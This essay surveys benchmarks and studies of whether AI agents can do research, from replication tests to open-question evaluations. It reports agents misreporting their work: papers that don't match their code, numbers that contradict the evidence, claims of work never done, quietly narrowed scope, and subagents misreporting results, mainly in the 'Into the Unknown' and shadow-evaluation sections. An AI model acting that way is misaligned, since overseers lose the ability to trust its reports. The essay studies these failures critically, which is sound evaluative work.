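Suppose a new agent has a 5% chance of being capable of original research, and that any capable agent would pass the test. If only 20% of all new agents pass, a pass raises that chance to 25%. If 95% pass, a pass raises it only to about 5.3%. A high score on CORE-Bench would have been fairly strong evidence of this capability in 2024, when hardly any agent could get one, but now it is very weak evidence.

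A low replication score under a time limit probably doesn't rule out the ability to do original research. The human experts' best attempts at PaperBench averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and presumably some of those experts can do original research.

Passing a replication benchmark isn't enough to succeed at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents running Opus 4.8, a later model than the one that solved CORE-Bench, did all the engineering on two open questions, but the original authors rejected both papers. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can have the engineering skills and still fail at the research. Replication scores still help explain such failures, because if an agent replicates well but makes no progress on an open question, an inability to run the experiments is a less likely cause.

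## What machine-learning contests and timed research tasks measure

Machine-learning contests and timed research tasks give the agent a goal and a metric but no finished study to follow. The agent chooses the method, so it makes more of the decisions than it would in a replication. The hospital benchmark was a test of this kind.

### Four tests with a fixed goal and a free method

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) has seven research-engineering tasks that human experts also attempted. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks taken from 17 machine-learning papers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training,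 the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Budget per run | Scoring | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | A contest's description and data | 24 hours, one graphics processor | The contest's own metric | The contest's leaderboard |
| RE-Bench | A task and a weak starting solution | Varied; the comparison covers 2 to 32 hours in total | A number such as running time or accuracy | 71 attempts by experts |
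| AIRS-Bench | A problem, a dataset and a metric, but no code | 24 hours, one graphics processor | Performance on hidden test data | The best published result |
| PostTrainBench | A raw model and a target test, but no code or training data | 10 hours, one graphics processor | The trained model's score on the target test | The developers' own post-trained versions |

When MLE-bench launched, the best system tested used OpenAI's o1-preview and earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. A medal means the agent's score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. But the people on that leaderboard had chosen to enter the contest and often worked on it for weeks. Many also published their methods afterwards, so an agent that picks a good method may be reproducing a winner's method from its training data.

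### Why more time helped the experts more

RE-Bench allows a closer comparison because human experts and agents worked on the same tasks under time limits. Wijk and colleagues scaled the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

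One explanation is that short budgets reward fast coding, while longer ones reward recognizing a poor first approach and finding a better one. Agents did tend to peak early. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), in a comparison of benchmarks, lists 12 minutes to two hours as the time an agent needs to reach its best score on RE-Bench. An agent that peaks after two hours gains nothing from the remaining six hours, and a better choice of approach is one thing that might have helped.

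But the experts probably spent much of their first two hours reading the task and setting up, which would make them look worse at the start however good their judgement was. Agents may have stalled because they lost track of a long session, or because they couldn't debug their second idea. The 32 hours were spread over several attempts, so the human score partly reflects several experts trying different approaches. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give stalled agents an expert's next approach and see how much the gap narrowed.

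These results are also dated, because the agents ran on models from 2024 and the point at which people overtake them has presumably moved a good deal since. The design is still useful, because a single score at eight hours would have hidden the difference between a fast start and steady progress.

### What the agents chose

AIRS-Bench gives the agent more freedom than RE-Bench in one respect, because it provides no starting solution to improve. In one task, the agent must write a program that solves short arithmetic word problems. The agent receives the training data and the scoring script, but not the best published score or the method behind it.

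Because the tasks use different metrics, Lupidi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst))

Here "worst" is the lowest result from any agent, "record" is the best published result, and φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible|. Suppose the worst agent gets 0% accuracy, the record is 99%, and a new agent gets 90%. Their φ values are 0, 2 and 1, so the new agent scores 0.5. Going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 0% to 90%, because each removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

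The 14 agents in the launch study used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Only 59.3% of their runs produced a valid submission, and the average score was 0.241. Agents beat the published record on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. Much higher averages have appeared since. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) report 0.684 in *AI Research Preference Models* for an ordinary agent built on the newer Qwen3.6-27B, though they also changed how the agent checks its own progress. The launch average also included many weak agents, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

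Lupidi and colleagues say that the tasks cover the full research lifecycle, including idea generation. That is true if an idea means a way to raise the metric. One of Foster and colleagues' agents scored 95.7% on the word problems, above the record of 94.2%. It told a ready-made language model to separate the relevant numbers from the distracting ones, collected ten answers to each problem and took a majority vote. The agent chose this method, and it is sensible engineering, but the result explains little about why distracting numbers mislead language models, and AIRS-Bench gives no credit for finding out.

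PostTrainBench leaves even more of the method to the agent. Each agent works on 28 combinations of four small raw models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, health advice and other skills. It must find or create its own training data, choose a training method and decide how to divide its ten hours. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks for both violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the raw model's score.

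Rank and colleagues give a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training a model to write short programs. The agent found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, that run was 38% complete and needed nine more hours, more than the budget allowed. The run ended because the command timed out. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, got a working model, and used the remaining time for another round with 30,000. The share of test problems the model solved rose from 0% to 37.3%.

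The agent made several real decisions about data and method, and its score depended on them. But it should also have decided when to stop the first run, which instead ended when the budget ran out. A researcher watching that run would probably have stopped it within minutes.

The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the developers' own versions. However, the raw models averaged 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so some of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format.

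Agents sometimes train a model to a higher score than its developer did. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version gets 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to do well on only one test. A large part of post-training is normally deciding what a model should be good at, and in the benchmark that is already decided.

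*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the raw model and 44.8% for the official one. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79% of the gap. The best agent at launch closed 36% of the corresponding gap. Agents have clearly improved, although the two figures are only loosely comparable because the earlier one covers all four models.

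It is harder to say how much of the improvement on this benchmark comes from better choices by models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One organises data-preparation attempts in a tree and records what worked. Another gives the agent explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. People made some of the decisions about how to search in these systems, and the score doesn't separate their contribution from the model's.

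### Hours of specified work

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR fits a curve in which an agent's chance of success falls as the human time *t* increases. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1. It would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only one hour. The agent itself might take 20 minutes over a four-hour task, because the horizon counts human working time.

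That time starts once somebody has written the task. If an engineer needs 12 hours to get the hospital's figure back to 90, the task counts as 12 hours long, even if the research group took two months to decide that the model was worth fixing. Longer tasks probably involve more choices of method and more chances to get stuck, so a rising horizon is some evidence about the narrower decisions. But a long horizon doesn't show whether an AI could have set the tasks, since people set all of them.

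According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. Anthropic estimates that this task length has recently doubled roughly every four months. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which it described as the most it could measure without new tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The time horizon is therefore no longer very useful for ranking the strongest models, even on specified tasks.

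Anthropic's test, in which models speed up a small training program, leaves more room for improvement. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52x eleven months later. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up. It considers comparing models on the same code more informative.

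Going from a 3x to a 52x speedup surely took better choices about which optimisation to try. But the agent can time its program after each change, so a bad choice is quick to detect and presumably easy to undo. The test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at improving a program when it has a reliable measure of success.

### Choosing the next experiment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that agents can't "hill-climb", or improve a metric step by step, into choosing candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed. This seems right about evidence, because a fixed metric already defines success. It's less clearly right about choosing hypotheses and recognising failure, because an agent with a limited number of experiments has to choose what to try and drop what isn't working, and may score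 badly if it chooses poorly.

On *FML-bench*, a simple rule nearly tied with an elaborate tree search, but Zou and colleagues found that the rule's results depended on the task. It ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth where they rarely did. The rule discards any change that doesn't immediately improve the metric, so it can't go through a worse result to reach a better one.

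Zou and colleagues then wrote an agent that starts with the simple rule. If the metric stops improving for a set number of steps, the agent opens several branches from its best earlier attempts. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with about 0.19 for both the simple rule and the tree search.

The added rule concerns when to abandon an approach, the last decision in the hospital project. The higher score is some evidence that the benchmark rewards making that decision well. But the gain is small, and the test used the same 18 tasks that had led to the idea. Because people wrote the rule, the result is also little evidence of whether GPT-5.4, the model inside every agent, can judge when to give up.

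Over 324 runs, the variety of solutions an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final improvement (0.01). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better (0.12), as did those that concentrated on fewer directions (the correlation with scattered exploration was −0.14). I wouldn't base a design on correlations this weak, particularly as the study examined 12 such measures.

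Foster and colleagues tested the choice of experiments more directly. Writing a candidate program takes little time but running it can take hours, so at each step on AIRS-Bench their agent wrote 15 candidates and ran only one. In the basic version, the agent chose at random. In the second, a language model read the candidates along with earlier attempts and their scores, compared the candidates in pairs and picked a winner. A third version could also spend five minutes on small pilot experiments before choosing. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the candidates, with no special training for either task.

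For an upper limit, Foster and colleagues ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the one with the best validation score, without charging the agent for the extra runs. This makes it possible to calculate something like the ratio from the earlier section on checking benchmarks, with this perfect short-term choice in place of the expert's:

| How the agent chose | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
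|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| By judgement alone | 0.711 | 42% |
| By judgement after pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running every candidate | 0.748 | 100% |

Both guided versions also matched the random version's final score after about 15 of the 24 hours. So the score does depend on the choice of the next experiment, and the model seems to choose better than chance. The evidence is only just statistically significant. On a randomly chosen task, a run guided by judgement alone had a 59% chance of beating a random run, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 50.7%. The version with pilot experiments also had a 59% chance, with an interval starting at 50.2%.

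The whole gap is also small, since choosing perfectly at each step would have added only 0.064 to a score of 0.684. All 15 candidates came from the same model modifying the same earlier program, so they may not have differed much. The random choice was made from the agent's own ideas, which is a much higher standard than a random direction.

Foster and colleagues also tested judgement on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. Three leading models picked the program that led to the better result in 65% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84.0% with four hours. The 65% to 67% range is closer to a measure of research taste, because those models ran no experiments before choosing. The higher figures also reflect skill at designing pilot experiments, and the prompt had suggested some ways to design them.

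### Giving agents the winning idea

If agents do badly because they choose poor approaches, telling them a good one should help a lot. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this with five tasks from 2025 conference papers. Each task kept the paper's data, scoring scripts and older methods but left out the new method the paper proposed. A GPT-5 agent, told to beat the older methods, did so in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

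Even after the agent received a short description of the missing idea, it did worse than the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than finding ideas. In one run that supports this conclusion, the agent correctly restated the idea, which was to train a model that generates extra practice data, but its generator never produced any data.

Results on the other tasks are less clear. On a materials-science task, the hinted agent reached 83% of the paper's score, while the best of three runs without the hint reached 49% and the other two scored nothing. Each task seems to have had only one hinted run, and runs with the same setup varied widely, so the comparison doesn't show precisely how much the missing idea mattered.

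InnovatorBench has 20 language-model research tasks and a similar optional hint, which gives the model the reference method. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.0 without the hint and 13.9 with it, on a scale where the reference solution scores about 80. With the hint, its score rose from 13.0 to 22.7 on designing loss functions, the formulas that a model minimises during training, but fell from 22.7 to 1.0 on creating additional training data.

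Wu and colleagues attribute the falls to coding errors. With the hint, the agent tried to copy a method it couldn't implement, instead of using the simpler methods it could get to work without the hint. An expert's approach is therefore not always the best one for the agent, and choosing a method within its abilities may be good judgement. The models were from 2025, and models that are better at coding might gain more from the same hints.

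The logs also contain bad decisions that had little to do with coding. In one InnovatorBench run, an agent with about 21 hours left stopped a training job that needed about 10. In ResearchGym, agents rarely explored different approaches, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the literature. On one task, which required learning new categories without forgetting old ones, more than 20 runs all followed the same recipe under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the older methods in the supplied code often influenced the agents' early choice of approach, which the designers had left open.

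## What happens when agents are given an open research question

Unlike a contest, an open research question comes with no score to raise, so the agent also has to work out what evidence would answer it. Researchers have graded the results in two main ways. Either experts supply the question and set the standard for the agent's paper, or developers submit a system's papers to a conference, where reviewers score them like any other submission.

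### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran shadow evaluations using two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public at the time, which guarded against contamination.

One question in the paper was whether a language model's persona, its stable patterns of behaviour, could be split into parts and each part controlled using changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For example, training a model to write more formally changes its weights, and the difference between the old and new weights can then be used to adjust how formally it writes.

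The other question was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model materially less accurate and stay silent when the change in data is harmless. It has to work before anyone knows the right answers. In the hospital project, a similar alarm might have warned the second hospital about the missed pneumonia cases before a radiologist had labelled any images.

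The agents' instructions set requirements beyond the research questions. The personas agent had to work by changing the model's weights, show whether the traits could be combined, and test at least one behaviour it hadn't trained. The alarm agent could choose its own approach, but its contribution had to depend on a distinctive feature of TabPFN-like models, and the instructions listed four. That list seems to have narrowed the search a little, although Kirgis and colleagues say the authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths.

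Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors and open access to the web. It could start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a conference review form. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

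### Good first ideas, abandoned early

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed a fault that kept crashing four rented machines, and collected outside reviews through a browser and email. People stepped in only to repair a scaffold bug, extend the deadline, and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of 11 coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

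Both graders also found Opus 4.8's first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, which is some evidence that it can choose sensible hypotheses once it has a question. But experts' early approaches often fail, so this similarity shows only that the agent started where an expert might have.

The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. A quick test of the first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had barred the agents from writing for the first 48 hours, because pilot runs had also explored too little, but a subagent could waive the rule. The agent then dropped its most ambitious claim, that traits would carry over to behaviours it hadn't trained, when an early test found no effect.

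The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests used real datasets that it had altered to imitate a change in conditions. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the argument "proof by example".

Small tests are risky for an agent that drops whatever fails. If a good idea has a 30% chance of showing a benefit in a small test, the agent will discard 70% of its good ideas. Both agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

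In the alarm run, however, the agent was probably right that the ideas it dropped wouldn't work, though its evidence was weak. Nguyen wrote in his review that, in his experience, the signals it tried don't work. The agent's mistake came afterwards, when it treated a few failures as proof that nothing would work and didn't look for another approach. So this run is better evidence of trouble starting over than of trouble recognising a dead end.

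The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, such as the hand-picked personality traits. But it listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

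Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which has agents work from an idea to a finished paper, warns that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

The agents had enough credits left to start over. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. The agent in the personas run came closest to restarting when it spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which failed.

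Criticism had a similar effect when agents picked their own questions. In runs by Fujimura, an AI critic raised 21 to 26 points per run. The agent adopted most of them but never switched to another question, though its first choice may have been the best candidate. In every run, the criticism changed how the agent measured or compared results. In one, the agent stopped measuring how smooth a curve was and instead counted false alarms and misses on later data. So criticism can improve an agent's idea of what would count as an answer without changing its question.

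### The rerun and the missing follow-ups

A weak scaffold might explain these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and told the agent to keep working.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It went through hypotheses for most of that time and began testing one at scale only after most of the money was gone. It seems to have settled on a hypothesis too late, whereas Opus 4.8 had done so too early. The result was much like Opus 4.8's, with small experiments, no new contribution and badly formatted figures, though this agent did find real data in which conditions had changed, which was an improvement. This assessment comes from Kirgis and colleagues, because the author grades cover only the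 Opus 4.8 papers.

Not everyone thinks the rerun settles the matter. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, reports criticism from Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. Lu thinks the scaffold had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive one would easily have fixed some of the problems. He may well be right about page limits and unspent budgets. A scaffold could also force the agent to restart after three bad reviews. But the scaffold's author would then deserve part of the credit for a better paper, as with the hand-written search strategies on *FML-bench*.

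The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into an early belief. It is hard to tell from the logs which explanation is right, but an experiment could test this. The agents could start subagents with no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over. If forcing them to start over this way produced good new approaches, lock-in would be the better explanation.

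Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still described only the first results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they planned to repeat the evaluations regularly. The graded evidence therefore comes from a model that several others have since surpassed.

### How much two rejections can show

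Let *p* be the chance that an agent's paper is good enough for its graders to accept. If the two trials are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − p)². The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which two failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Two rejections are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Before the runs, the median prediction among 12 coauthors was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If each paper had that chance, both would still have failed 49% of the time. The trials also shared a model and a scaffold, so they may provide less information than two independent trials would.

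The grades and logs are more informative than the count of failures. Both papers scored well below the acceptance threshold, and similar problems appeared in two pilot runs and the rerun, so it is unlikely that the agents nearly succeeded and were unlucky. These results don't show how the agents would do on a different kind of question, such as one that needs a long series of small improvements instead of a new idea.

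The graders could have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he wouldn't put that in a real review. But many of the faults don't depend on anyone's preferred approach. The alarm paper drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

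The core team's expectations could also have influenced which questions it chose and how it read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team published predictions, reviews and most of the run records so that others can check. The project's leaders say in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

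The agents also had to hand in a paper. A researcher who had found nothing after five days might reasonably have written nothing or asked for a different question. The alarm agent could do neither, which may have led it to write a paper about a negative result. But the requirement doesn't explain why it stopped looking for alternatives with most of its time left.

A separate test by the research organisation Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new way of training language models. They compared the gains with those from a published method the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts reached 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The score is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on a grader's taste.

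However, Owen and Bye used a single published method for comparison, and researchers who look for a better training method and fail usually don't publish a paper. The shadow evaluations have the same selection bias, because both questions had already led people to papers they considered worth submitting. Neither test measures how often a capable researcher would succeed with the same question and budget.

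### Fifteen directions from scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents on more questions by using a more detailed specification. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, who chose 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each paper, the scientist proposed a follow-up that nobody had published. The agent received the paper, its code and its data, and had to carry out the follow-up and write it up.

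Answers to an open question are hard to grade because so many different papers are possible. Lee and colleagues first use the scientist's direction to exclude most of the papers an agent could write, then use a list of necessary conditions to define which of the rest would succeed. Graders check these conditions one at a time, so they don't have to decide whether a paper is good science in general.

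In the hospital project, the direction might be to find out how much of the drop in accuracy comes from labelling. The conditions might require two radiologists for each image, a separate result for each scanner and a log entry behind every number. A grader could check whether these conditions were met without knowing the answer. But whoever wrote the direction and conditions would already have guessed that the labels mattered and decided what evidence would be convincing.

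The real task descriptions specify every condition in advance, what the agent must keep fixed, and which parts of the method it may choose. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first drafts of the descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits.

The agent still has some choice. About half of the directions are exploratory. In one, for example, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and must decide which experiments would show this. Others set a target to beat, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements than existing methods need, and are closer to the contests in the previous section.

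Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit and up to five relaunches if they stopped before finishing. A submission was valid if it met three standards:

- Integrity: the paper's claims match the code and the records.
- Completeness: the required files and descriptions are all there.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents never passed. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete.

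If the projects are independent, a single agent that fails all 15 has a success rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%, at 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than 78%. Treating all 135 submissions as separate trials would make the bound misleadingly tight because the agents worked on the same 15 projects.

### Why none of the 135 passed

The scoring is strict because a submission has to pass every item in the rubrics. An agent with an 84% chance of passing each of 20 independent items would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of the items specific to the research directions, but none of its 15 papers was sufficient. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items under each standard, four of them were sufficient.

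Some items concern record-keeping more than research judgement. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the final tests, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. Good records matter, and the integrity failures are serious, but a score of zero doesn't mean every agent's scientific work was worthless.

Nobody has shown that all 15 projects can succeed, either. The scientists believed the follow-ups would merit publication if done well, but no one had done them. If one of the directions is a dead end, even an excellent researcher would fail to meet its target.

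The logs are better evidence of judgement. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, found that its method performed worse than an existing one on all three new materials it tested. After trying many times to improve the method, it wrote the paper around that result.

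This result resembles that of the shadow evaluations, though it comes from a different team and covers different fields and newer models. It's probably the strongest evidence so far that agents struggle to recover when a research approach fails.

In 21 submissions, the agent reduced the scope of the project without permission. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, though they acknowledge that such changes can be reasonable in research. A scientist who learned halfway through that an easier comparison would answer the question might be right to switch, but an agent that did the same would lose points in this benchmark. The score therefore can't distinguish a good decision to change direction from an attempt to avoid difficult work.

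The integrity results also seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers here, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the same model to deceive its graders. Subagents misreported results five times in those runs, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception aimed at a higher score, whereas a careless mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. The instruction to double-check may also have helped.

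GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favour. As a check, the scientists read three anonymous AI papers for each project. The automated grading agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether the papers had followed the direction successfully. The scientists also made 73 criticisms about whether the papers were close to their own work in quality and impact, and agreement on these was much lower. The rubrics covered about 75% of them, and the grader agreed with about 64% of those covered, or roughly half of the 73.

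The perfect agreement is also weak evidence of the grader's accuracy, because none of the papers was valid and a grader that failed everything would presumably have agreed as well. Kirgis and colleagues note the same problem with their AI reviewers, which correctly rejected two papers. Neither study shows that an automated reviewer would recognise a good paper.

### Papers sent to blind reviewers

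The systems whose papers developers submit to conferences sometimes choose their own questions. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, generates an idea, tests it and writes a paper. According to Huxiu, people assigned it a subject, the weaknesses of machine learning, and it proposed studies within that area. In 2025 its developers entered three of its papers for review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. *Nature* published an article on the upgraded system in March 2026.

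One success in three submissions is easier to interpret than one success alone, but that count leaves out drafts that were never submitted for review. If people pick the most promising drafts, they make some of the decisions about which ideas to pursue and which to abandon.

The company Intology says that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The paper describes a way to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Readers can't tell from an announced acceptance how many earlier papers failed, or from the reviewers' scores who chose the topic.

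Even when the number of attempts is known, reviewing is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and the second rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

We can use these figures to estimate how much luck could help. Suppose a conference accepts 25 of every 100 papers and two committees disagree on 25. Only the second committee accepts about half of those 25, or 12.5 papers. They come from the 75 that the first committee rejected, so a rejected paper has a one in six chance on a second try. With three such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%.

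This is too generous to very bad papers, because many of the 75 were probably close to the threshold. But workshops usually have lower standards than main conferences. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system can do good research, and even weaker evidence that it can choose a good question.

*MLR-Bench* uses language models as reviewers, which makes it cheap to grade many papers. In its end-to-end version, people supply topics drawn from workshops, and the agent proposes its own idea within a topic. The agent therefore has more choice over the question than in a shadow evaluation. But Lee and colleagues report that about 80% of the benchmark's coding-agent tasks contained fabricated or invalid results, which a reviewer who reads only the paper may well miss.

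### Who chose what

The six decisions from the hospital project can be applied to these designs:

| Decision | Shadow evaluations | *Into the Unknown* | AI Scientist under blind review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem | Original authors | Scientist | People set the area |
| Which question | Original authors | Scientist | System |
| What counts as an answer | Partly the authors' instructions, partly the agent | Scientist | System, subject to reviewers |
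| Which hypothesis and method | Agent, within the instructions | Agent, within the permitted choices | System |
| Which experiment next | Agent | Agent | System |
| When to stop or start over | Agent, but it must submit a paper | Agent, but it can't change the direction | System, and people if they select the papers |

The shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown* test the later decisions well. An agent can fail them by running an uninformative experiment or staying with a bad approach, and the logs contain examples of both. But people supplied the question in both designs, as they did in Epoch AI's test. Kapoor acknowledges in the *Nature* story that the shadow evaluations didn't assess research taste, by which he means deciding at the outset what to study.

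Blind review can take the choice of question into account, but the score doesn't separate that choice from the execution. A weak paper may come from a poor question, poor execution or both, which is one reason Lee and colleagues supplied the research direction. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because careful work can make a paper on a fairly dull question publishable.

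## Tests of proposing and judging research ideas

A test can separate choosing an idea from carrying it out by ending once the model has proposed a study or picked the better of two proposals. Scoring is then the hard part. A program can count how many pneumonia cases a model catches, but it can't determine whether the second hospital's missed cases deserved three months of work. Test designers therefore need another standard for the right answer. They have tried experts' opinions, later citations and papers, hindsight, and the results of experiments, and each of these rewards something slightly different from good judgement.

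### Expert ratings before and after execution

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. They matched each idea with one on the same topic from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, in seven set topics such as bias and coding. The agent read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. It then removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs.

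A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI ideas by their wording. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI and human ideas apart. In blind reviews, 79 researchers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

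In a third condition, one of the researchers picked the agent's best ideas by hand. These ideas had an average overall score of 5.34, and only 17 of the 49 were among the agent's own top picks. The agent had probably written better ideas than the ones it chose.

The reviewers' ratings were an unreliable standard. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter 56.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same measure gave 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which came with results. Overall scores also correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) but barely with how feasible it seemed (0.10). The human ideas were also not their writers' best work. Most writers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

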